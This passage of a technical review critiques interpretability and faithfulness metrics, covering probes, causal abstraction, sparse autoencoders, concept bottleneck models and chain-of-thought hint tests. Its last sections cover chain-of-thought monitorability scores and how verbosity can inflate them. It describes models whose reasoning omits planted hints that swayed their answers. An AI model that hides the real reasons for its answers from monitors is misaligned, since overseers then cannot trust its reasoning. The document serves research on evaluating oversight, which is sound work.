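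Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks best. The linear probe is 97.2% accurate on real tags using ELMo's first layer, 96.6% using its second, and 96.3% using a version whose layers above the word representations are untrained. The second layer has the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Its accuracy alone would make it seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because it is only 0.3 points above the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there must rely more on something the model learned.

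This explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure, because accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation.

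An alternative is to build the penalty for probe complexity into the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The paper argues that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to whichever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still helps predict the label. All 50 main probes beat this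 control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Probes show what somebody can read from a network, which may differ from what the network uses. Researchers use causal abstraction to try to find what the network uses by intervening on its activations. They propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then look for the part of the activations that carries it.

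Interchange intervention accuracy is used to test whether a network works the way a proposed algorithm does. In a task from the circuit studies, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple algorithm for this task records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers run the network on this sentence and on one where the giver was named first. They then copy the activations thought to store the giver's position from that other run into the run on the original sentence. With the position changed to first, the algorithm outputs the second name, "John", instead of "Mary". The accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

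The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations to put the variable in a few known coordinates. After the swap, they run the map backwards and let the network continue. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. Two of these do most of the work:

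- **No two inputs produce the same activations.** The map can then identify the exact input and look up what the algorithm's variable should be.
- **Each layer can lead to every possible output.** The map can then turn the activations after a swap into ones that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They compared using individual neurons without a map, using a linear map, and using a small reversible neural network whose size they could vary. Their first task was a yes-or-no question about whether two pairs of items were both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tried fit a small trained network well in its early layers and much worse in its third. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern and could read it as evidence of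 where the network computes each step. With the non-linear map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. The largest non-linear maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also used the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every step, including before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their untrained versions also aligned perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task, but they are experimental evidence that the map can supply the missing ability.

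The maps sometimes failed, though. A third algorithm for the equality task, which stores only the first item, stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. In the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, and it doesn't require deciding how complex a map should be.

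One response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the feature linearly. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own while the model learned the task, as a good measure should. But they could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself and so may also learn some of the task. Linear maps would also miss features that networks encode in other ways, such as days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle.

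Reporting every map's accuracy on an untrained copy of the same network would help. The eight-layer map is about as accurate on the untrained copy as on the trained network, so its near-perfect score is not evidence of what the model learned.

### Two ways to enlarge a sparse autoencoder

Probes and alignment maps look for something the researcher has chosen in advance. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described earlier instead learn their own list of features, called a dictionary. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation:

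x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features. The dictionary's width is m, and L0 is the number of non-zero strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises or limits the number of active features. A common score is explained variance, which is 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation and 1 for one that reconstructs every activation perfectly.

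Both m and L0 are forms of size, and increasing either one tends to improve reconstruction. With more active features, the sum has more terms with which to approximate the activation. Each activation at one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so an autoencoder allowed 2,304 active features could in principle rebuild any activation exactly, even from a wide dictionary of random directions.

A wider dictionary can have more specific entries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide dictionary could achieve perfect reconstruction with a single active feature. It would have a separate entry for every activation, as in the include-everything baseline, and nobody would learn anything from reading it. In their tests of real autoencoders, larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better but were sometimes worse at isolating concepts.

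Researchers therefore compare autoencoders, like circuits, at a range of sizes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines, because many of their other metrics also correlate strongly with L0. They trained more than 200 autoencoders, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000.

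Better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't guarantee better features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which contain smaller dictionaries that must each work alone, reconstruct slightly worse than other autoencoders at the same L0, but they scored best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics in the usual range of L0. Their advantage in separating concepts also grew with width. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports the same pattern on artificial data where the true features are known, so the Matryoshka results are probably not specific to the benchmark.

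### What random baselines found

Matching L0 and width makes autoencoders comparable, but it doesn't show how much of their performance comes from size alone. Two research groups tested the effect of size by randomising different things.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then had a language model describe a sample of features and scored the descriptions. The trained and random versions of the largest model got similar scores, but the gap was wider for small models. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random representation, so that no feature could consistently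 respond to a word.

That control helps explain the result. A random network still responds differently to "dog" and "cat", so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "dog". The description "fires on the word dog" is correct and its high score is justified, but it reveals nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A measure of this spread can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones when description scores can't.

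Dictionary width may also confound Heap and colleagues' comparison between models. Scores rose with model size for both trained and random networks. Each dictionary was 64 times as wide as the model's activations, so the smallest model's dictionary had about 33,000 features and the largest model's about 262,000. They speculate that features in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to classify. If so, larger models look more interpretable partly because their dictionaries are larger.

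Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They used dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared normal training with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the features are random, apart from a threshold.
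- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they started.

Their abstract says that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version. With 160 active features, it explained 79% of the variance and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 85% and 0.90 after full training. It also did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. The two fully frozen versions explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with about 0.73 for the trained autoencoder.

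The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they may seem. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random starting direction still lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, and two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder is free to learn throughout training. The results therefore seem to show that a little training on top of a random start is enough for high scores, rather than that training is unnecessary.

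Width most clearly affects sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature in the dictionary predicts a concept such as positive sentiment. With 225 active features, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65; guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidate features. If the usefulness of random features follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 73,728 about 4.3. A wide dictionary can therefore contain a good feature for almost any concept without having learned the concept, so a sparse probing score needs to be compared with that of a random dictionary of the same width.

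They also ran a test in which the true features were known, building artificial activations from 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had exactly the right width and L0. When some features appeared more often than others, as they do in language, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to whether the features were right, even when the autoencoders were the right size.

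Random baselines reveal when a metric gives scores that are too high. A metric could also score correct features too low. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks for both errors using artificial data. It includes a random autoencoder, tuned to have about 25 active features like the trained one it imitates, and an "oracle" that uses the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the oracle first and the random autoencoder near the bottom.

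### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in, whereas an autoencoder's features are named after training. To classify a photograph of a bird, the model first computes a score for each concept on a list, such as "red beak" or "long tail", and then uses a weighted sum of the scores to choose a species. This should make every decision easy to explain, as long as each score measures the concept it is named after.

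Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, show that accuracy can't establish this, because a long enough list works even if the concepts are random. These models usually start with an existing image network that turns the picture into d numbers. Each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the weights are random, then k concepts give k random sums, and once k reaches d the final layer can solve for the original numbers, as in a set of simultaneous equations. It can then reproduce any linear classifier that works directly on the image network, whatever the concepts are called. For smaller k, they prove that the expected squared error is at most

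λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

where w is the classifier being imitated and λ measures how much the image network's output varies. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added. For an image network that outputs 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve it and 512 bring it to zero.

To limit this leakage, Srivastava and colleagues count the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They then compare models at the same NEC. At an NEC of 5, a person can read every concept behind a decision. The table shows accuracy at this level for random concepts, three earlier methods that get their concepts from a language model, and their own method, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check that the concepts are visible in the training images:

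| Dataset and image network | Random | LF-CBM | LM4CV | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 53.7% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 3.8% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB (200 bird species), CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 3.6% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | – | 75.8% |

The cap works fairly well in the first three rows. Random concepts come close to the best possible accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the NEC is large, but they are 21 points behind VLG-CBM when it is 5.

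In the last row, which uses a different image network, random concepts reach 68.9% on the bird photographs, 15 points above LF-CBM and only 7 below VLG-CBM. One reason may be that the cap limits how many concepts each class uses but not how many it can choose from. The random model had 512 concepts, which allows about 290 billion different sets of five for each species. The image network may also separate the species so well that almost any few sums of its output are enough to tell them apart. Either way, an NEC of 5 doesn't guarantee that accuracy reflects meaningful concepts, so the accuracy still has to be reported beside the random baseline.

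The cap also restricts LM4CV more than the other methods. LM4CV connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total, which can't plausibly distinguish 200 species. The other methods can use a different five for each species. LM4CV's 3.6% mostly reflects this difference in design and is weak evidence of whether its concepts are accurate.

Raising the cap may add both useful concepts and leakage. Averaged over six caps from 5 to 30, LF-CBM's accuracy on the birds with CLIP is 52.7%, which is 21 points higher than at a cap of 5. Random concepts gain 15 points by the same comparison, so most of LF-CBM's improvement, though perhaps not all, could come from leakage.

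Showing users only a model's five most important concepts can misrepresent how it makes decisions if it was trained without a cap. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in models trained on the bird photographs. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's, but only 0.12% of the decisions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

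## Do written explanations that mention more factors look more faithful?

Researchers usually test a language model's written explanation by planting something in the input, checking that it changed the answer, and looking for it in the explanation. They do this because a written explanation doesn't mark any part of the input for them to delete. The test measures recall, so an explanation can score better just by mentioning more things.

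### The Counterfactual Test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test, in which an explanation counts as unfaithful if it leaves out an inserted word that changed the model's answer.

In one of their problems, the model is given a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument and must judge how it bears on the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention blue.

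An explanation that repeats the whole problem always passes and an empty one always fails, so a model could go from the worst score to the best without conveying anything about its reasons.

A larger search has the opposite effect, making explanations look less faithful. Atanasova and colleagues report the share of all problems for which they found at least one inserted word that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation. They tried up to 16 random insertions per problem, and up to 16 more from an editor model trained to find effective ones. For the same model on commonsense questions, random insertions revealed an unfaithful explanation on 42% of problems, the trained editor on 46%, and the two together on 59%. They note that trying more insertions could raise the figure further, and warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

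### Comparing words that matter with words that don't

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a useful explanation has to leave out the factors that didn't matter. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions an inserted word and how far that word shifted the model's probabilities. It uses every insertion, including those that left the answer unchanged. The shift is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers.

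For example, Siegel et al. (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B a text about a man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. The model was 99.8% sure that the text didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it became 93.8% sure that he was outdoors, a distance of 0.94 between the two sets of probabilities. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. The CCT penalizes the omission of "greyish" more heavily than the omission of a word that barely changed the probabilities.

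The two tests can disagree completely. These are the 2024 results for Llama 2 70B, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words left out of the explanation | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions with five options (ECQA) | 24% | 0.08 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 29% | 0.41 |
| Which of two sentences violates common sense (ComVE) | 70% | 0.17 |

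Llama's explanations for ECQA look the most faithful on the Counterfactual Test and the least faithful on the CCT. Siegel and colleagues found that these explanations mentioned most of the inserted words, and mentioned the influential ones only slightly more often than the rest. Llama was imitating 20 sample explanations written by people, and the samples for ECQA are long because they justify the right answer and refute the wrong ones.

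### What it means to game a metric

The 2025 paper turns this objection into a definition. A metric is α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though its explanations carry no information about which insertions mattered. In statistical terms, whether an explanation mentions a word must be independent of the word's impact. Siegel and colleagues prove four results:

- **The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable.** Repeating the input is enough.
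- **The CCT and a simpler version, the phi-CCT, are at most 0-gameable.** (These are two of the four theorems.) Independent quantities have a correlation of zero, given enough data.
- **F-AUROC, their other new metric, is at most 0.5-gameable.** If mentions are independent of impact, explanations mention influential and harmless words equally often, which is chance level on this metric.

The theorems rule out high scores from explanations with no information, but not from bad explanations that carry some. Every inserted word is an adjective or adverb, so a model trained on these metrics might learn to list the influential adjectives and adverbs and explain nothing else, a risk Siegel and colleagues raise themselves.

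### A verbose explainer and a concise one

The phi-CCT uses whether the model's top answer changed instead of the shift in probabilities, so it works on models that don't reveal their probabilities. It still accounts for 92% of the variation in the CCT across the experiments, compared with 9% for the original Counterfactual Test.

Let TPR be the share of answer-changing insertions that explanations mention, which is the score on the Counterfactual Test. Let FPR be the share of other insertions that they mention, and let k be the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then:

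phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 1,000 don't, so k is 0.1. A verbose explainer has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6, and a concise one has 0.4 and 0.05. The verbose explainer wins easily on the Counterfactual Test. On the phi-CCT the calculation is:

- **Verbose:** 0.316 × 0.3 / √(0.69 × 0.41) = 0.18
- **Concise:** 0.316 × 0.35 / √(0.09 × 1.01) = 0.37

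The verbose explainer mentions 90 words that mattered and 600 that didn't, so only 13% of its mentions are informative. The concise explainer mentions 40 words that mattered and 50 that didn't, so 44% of its mentions are informative.

However, the result depends on how often insertions change the answer, which has more to do with the researchers' choice of insertions than with the explanations. If we keep both explainers exactly as they are and change only k:

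| Answer-changing insertions : others | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 70 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 1 : 10 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With balanced classes, the concise explainer scores about a fifth higher than the verbose one, rather than twice as high, and when most insertions matter the verbose explainer scores higher. The top row is realistic, because only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on ComVE. Siegel and colleagues found that this model looked more faithful on both correlations when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. Using the correlation therefore removes the advantage of mentioning everything, but with random insertions it tends to favor explanations that mention little.

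This also weakens comparisons between tasks, including the CCT scores for Llama 2 above, because insertions matter more often on some tasks than others. The better evidence against the ECQA explanations is that they mentioned insertions barely more often when the insertions had more impact.

### Asking for several lengths

F-AUROC avoids the dependence on k by using only TPR and FPR. Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", including one with no instruction, and plot the two rates for each level. They add the points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and F-AUROC is the area under the tightest convex outline around all the points.

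In the example above, the verbose explainer would score 0.65 on its own and the concise one 0.675. If they were the same model following different instructions, that model would score 0.75, because it can offer either trade-off and the metric doesn't treat either length as the right one.

F-AUROC depends slightly on the number of prompts, because adding one can enlarge the outline but never shrink it. Models are therefore comparable only if they get the same number of prompts. Also, points below chance don't lower the score, so with limited data a model with uninformative explanations would score slightly above 0.5. Siegel and colleagues used the same five settings for every model and 20,000 insertions per task, which should keep both effects small.

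In tests of 75 models from 13 families, larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family on every metric. Of these metrics, F-AUROC tracked task accuracy most closely. Larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned more of the words that mattered at the same false positive rate, so their advantage can't come just from saying more.

Explanation length did account for much of the apparent difference in faithfulness between instruction-tuned models and their counterparts without that tuning. On the phi-CCT, the instruction-tuned models looked more faithful on ECQA and less faithful on e-SNLI. The models without instruction tuning copied the length of the human examples, which are longer than a typical instruction-tuned explanation on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI. At a given model size, the two kinds of model were often at different points on the same curve of TPR against FPR.

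These tests check only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so "The colour is irrelevant" counts as mentioning the colour, but a synonym for the inserted word doesn't count. The tasks also give models little incentive to hide anything. If the most plausible reason for an answer is usually the real one, a model can score well by writing what a person would write, which may partly explain why more capable models do better.

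### Do larger models explain better or just more broadly?

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models for a different kind of explanation: each model edited a text as little as possible so that its own answer would change. They then gave each model its edited text to classify, and measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the answer.

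A model could also score well on that measure by changing everything, for example by replacing a positive film review with an entirely new negative one. The researchers therefore measured how close the edited text stayed to the original and what share of the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. They chose this precision measure over recall because recall would have rewarded broader edits.

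| | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Edit changes the model's answer | 0.87 |
| Share of edits on human-marked evidence | 0.78 |
| Closeness to the original wording | 0.32 |
| Closeness in meaning | 0.16 |

Closeness rose slightly as model size increased. It would have fallen if larger models succeeded by rewriting more, so the improvement seems to come from better-chosen edits, at least on these two tasks.

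Narrower edits weren't always more faithful, though. When the researchers had models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits stayed closer to the original text and fell more often on passages that humans had marked, but they changed the answer less often. This prompt would have looked like an improvement if the researchers had measured only precision and closeness.

The effect of scale may also level off. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour. Copying the question into the explanation would presumably add little to the score, which measures only the improvement over predictions made without the explanation. Faithfulness rose steadily with size among six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

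### Planted hints

Studies of chains of thought (CoTs) often insert a whole hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", instead of a word. Researchers select the questions where the hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer, and call the CoT unfaithful if it omits the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the hint verbalization score as the share of these switched answers whose explanation names the hint as a reason. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses a similar score and treats higher values as more faithful.

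This is recall again. A model that credited every hint, whether or not it had any effect, would score 100%.

Chua and Evans (2025) considered this problem in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They found that DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of switched answers, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. But reasoning models' CoTs are often two to five times longer, so they might mention the professor only because they mention more factors overall.

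Chua and Evans answered this objection in three ways:

- **A strict judge.** They told the judge model to count a CoT only if it described the hint's effect on the answer. Repeating the hint wasn't enough.
- **False positives.** They also checked CoTs where the hint hadn't changed the answer, then combined precision and recall into an F1 score. Reasoning models still did better overall.
- **A random baseline.** They calculated the F1 that a model would get by acknowledging hints at random. This baseline isn't zero. If a hint changes 20% of answers, a model that always credits it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Reasoning models beat the baseline on all but two of the seven kinds of hint.

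They also asked ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, which made no significant difference. Length therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the gap.

It isn't irrelevant either. In pairs of CoTs from the same model, with the same question and the same answer, the shorter one was the one that left out the hint 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that is unavoidable, since acknowledging a hint takes words. Adjusting fully for length would remove part of the very behaviour the test is looking for. (Whether longer CoTs are easier to read or more complete is a separate question.)

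Graders differ in how much credit they give a passing mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 switched answers from 12 models. The first, a list of keyword patterns, found an acknowledgement in 74% of them. The second added a panel of language models to review the CoTs that the patterns had missed. This could only add acknowledgements, and it raised the rate to 83%. The third, a Claude model that judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, accepted 70%.

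The disagreement was largest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the patterns plus panel accepted 97% and Claude accepted 54%. A typical disputed CoT mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the problem, and reaches the same answer. Changing the grader moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh. A longer CoT is more likely to include a passing mention, so length presumably affects the looser graders more, though Young didn't test this.

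*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) is stricter still, requiring the CoT to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. A single mention no longer passes, but the rate still covers only answers that followed the preference. It needs to be reported with a false positive rate for the same reason as the others.

### Does a second chance reveal an incomplete explanation?

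Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests for almost the opposite reason. A CoT compresses a huge computation into a few sentences, so it will leave things out. They argue that a CoT that omits the hint may only be incomplete, and that the rest of it may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

To test this, they generated 128 CoTs for each question and kept those that reached the hinted answer. Their metric, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k such CoTs acknowledges the hint. If n CoTs reached the hinted answer and c of them acknowledge it, then:

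faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They reason that if the omissions come from compression, more attempts should eventually bring the hint to the surface, and that if the CoTs are truly unfaithful, more attempts shouldn't help.

For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, faithful@k rose to about 0.9 at k = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata, or consisted of black squares beside the suggested answers, extra attempts made little difference for most models. Qwen-3-32B was an exception and improved steadily on all three hints.

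An "at least one of k" score tends to rise with the number of attempts, which is a form of size, whatever the reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava answer this objection by arguing that if acknowledgements occurred at random, the curves should rise similarly for every kind of hint, apart from differences in the starting rate.

But differences in the starting rate can produce very different curves. On one set of science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched answers when it answered each question once, and the metadata in 10 of 2,282. Suppose every attempt were an independent lottery with those odds:

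| Hint | One attempt | At least one in 4 | At least one in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 17% | 53% | 95% |
| Metadata | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7% |

The lottery produces a steep curve for one hint and a nearly flat one for the other, much like the published results. The model is rough because Gemma's single answers came from a different sampling method and the odds surely vary between questions. Still, neither the contrast between hints nor the steady rise can show that the omissions come from compression. The lottery produces a similar contrast, and the chance of at least one success rises steadily with more attempts whenever the odds are above zero.

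The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found that only 5 of the 14 acknowledgements it reported were real, a precision of 36% and a false positive rate of 11%. If those errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged the hint would appear to do so at least once in 16 attempts 85% of the time. The judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar CoTs, so the true figure would be lower. It also missed 11 real acknowledgements, which lowers the score. A GPT-4o judge made only one false positive on the same 100 cases, so the experiment is worth rerunning with that judge.

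Zaman and Srivastava also have better evidence, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. They took CoTs that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that didn't mention it, and attached them to the question without the hint. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions. These CoTs therefore affect the answer, which supports the narrower claim that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the CoT played no part in the decision. The result doesn't help anyone who needs to know about the professor's hint, because a persuasive rationalisation for the hinted answer would also raise its probability.

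Sampling repeatedly is still a good idea. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run isn't definitive evidence of faithfulness because models' outputs vary. The average acknowledgement rate over many runs would capture that variation without rewarding extra attempts, and it is closer to what a reader gets from a single CoT. Researchers who also report faithful@k could calculate the same "at least one of k" rate for runs in which the hint didn't change the answer. If false acknowledgements accumulate just as quickly in those runs, a high faithful@k is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

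## Are longer chains of thought easier to monitor, or only scored that way?

A longer chain of thought (CoT) may show a monitor more of the model's reasoning, or it may only add words. The main measures differ on whether length should count.

### Two opposite views of legibility

Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade each CoT from 0 to 4 on legibility and on CoT coverage. Their grading prompt includes worked examples for a question about the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

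| Chain of thought | Legibility | CoT coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and does the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Does the same sum without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Complete reasoning, then a detour through an invented law of triangles | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks because Emmons and colleagues chose not to penalise verbosity or wrong turns. They want to know whether the reasoning the model needed is there and readable, because that would let a person spot a bad plan. They expect that one of the scores might fall if the plan were buried in irrelevant text, since the text would be hard to follow or the key step hard to find.

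CoT coverage behaves a lot like recall. A CoT that argued for every option in a multiple-choice question would contain the argument for the right one. Such a measure is reasonable for testing whether reasoning is missing, but a high score can't show that a CoT is easy to check.

The five models tested in 2025 had little room to score higher with longer chains of thought. Their legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and their CoT coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. At that level, the choice of grader matters as much as the choice of model. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered Qwen3 235B's legibility by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models under Gemini 2.5 Pro.

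In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) count length against legibility. Their definition of legibility includes efficiency, which they measure as 1/n for a CoT of n tokens, along with counts of repetition and backtracking. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716, so Gemma is about eight times as "legible" on the 1/n measure, regardless of what the two models wrote. The researchers acknowledge that a CoT that only states the answer would look ideal.

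They therefore add a second measure, transfer utility. They cut each CoT off after 2% of its steps, 4%, and so on, give the opening part to a small model, and record whether the small model gets the right answer. The score is the small models' average accuracy over all cut-off points.

Models with longer chains of thought tend to score higher on transfer utility. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between brevity and transfer utility is about −0.8. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks first on transfer utility and tenth on brevity, while OpenReasoning-32B ranks second on transfer utility and last on brevity. Measuring portions of a CoT as percentages may contribute to this pattern, because half of an average OpenReasoning CoT is about 2,900 tokens and half of an average Gemma CoT is about 340.

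Roytburg and colleagues checked for a length confound by regressing transfer utility on length and ranking the models by their residuals. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, which they take as evidence that the score reflects the content of the reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residuals from a regression always correlate with the original score at √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation that length explains. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, 0.73 implies an R² of about 0.47, so length would account for nearly half of the variation. Some of that could be a real benefit, since a small model may learn more from a fuller explanation.

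### A score that gives nothing for flagging everything

Neither of these measures checks whether a monitor catches anything. OpenAI's main measure, g-mean², does. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code and many of the tests, and plotted GPT-5.4's score against the length of its CoT at different levels of reasoning effort. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses g-mean² as its main measure. The formula is:

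g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

A monitor that flags every case has a true positive rate (TPR) of 1 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0.

Between those extremes, chance level depends on how often the monitor flags. A monitor that flags a share q of cases at random scores q(1 − q), which is 0.03 if it flags 3%, 0.21 if it flags 30% and 0.25 if it flags half. Suppose longer CoTs contain more that looks suspicious, so a monitor flags 30% of runs instead of 3% but still does no better than chance at identifying misbehavior. Its g-mean² would rise sevenfold while TPR − FPR stayed at zero, which is a reason to report TPR and FPR alongside g-mean².

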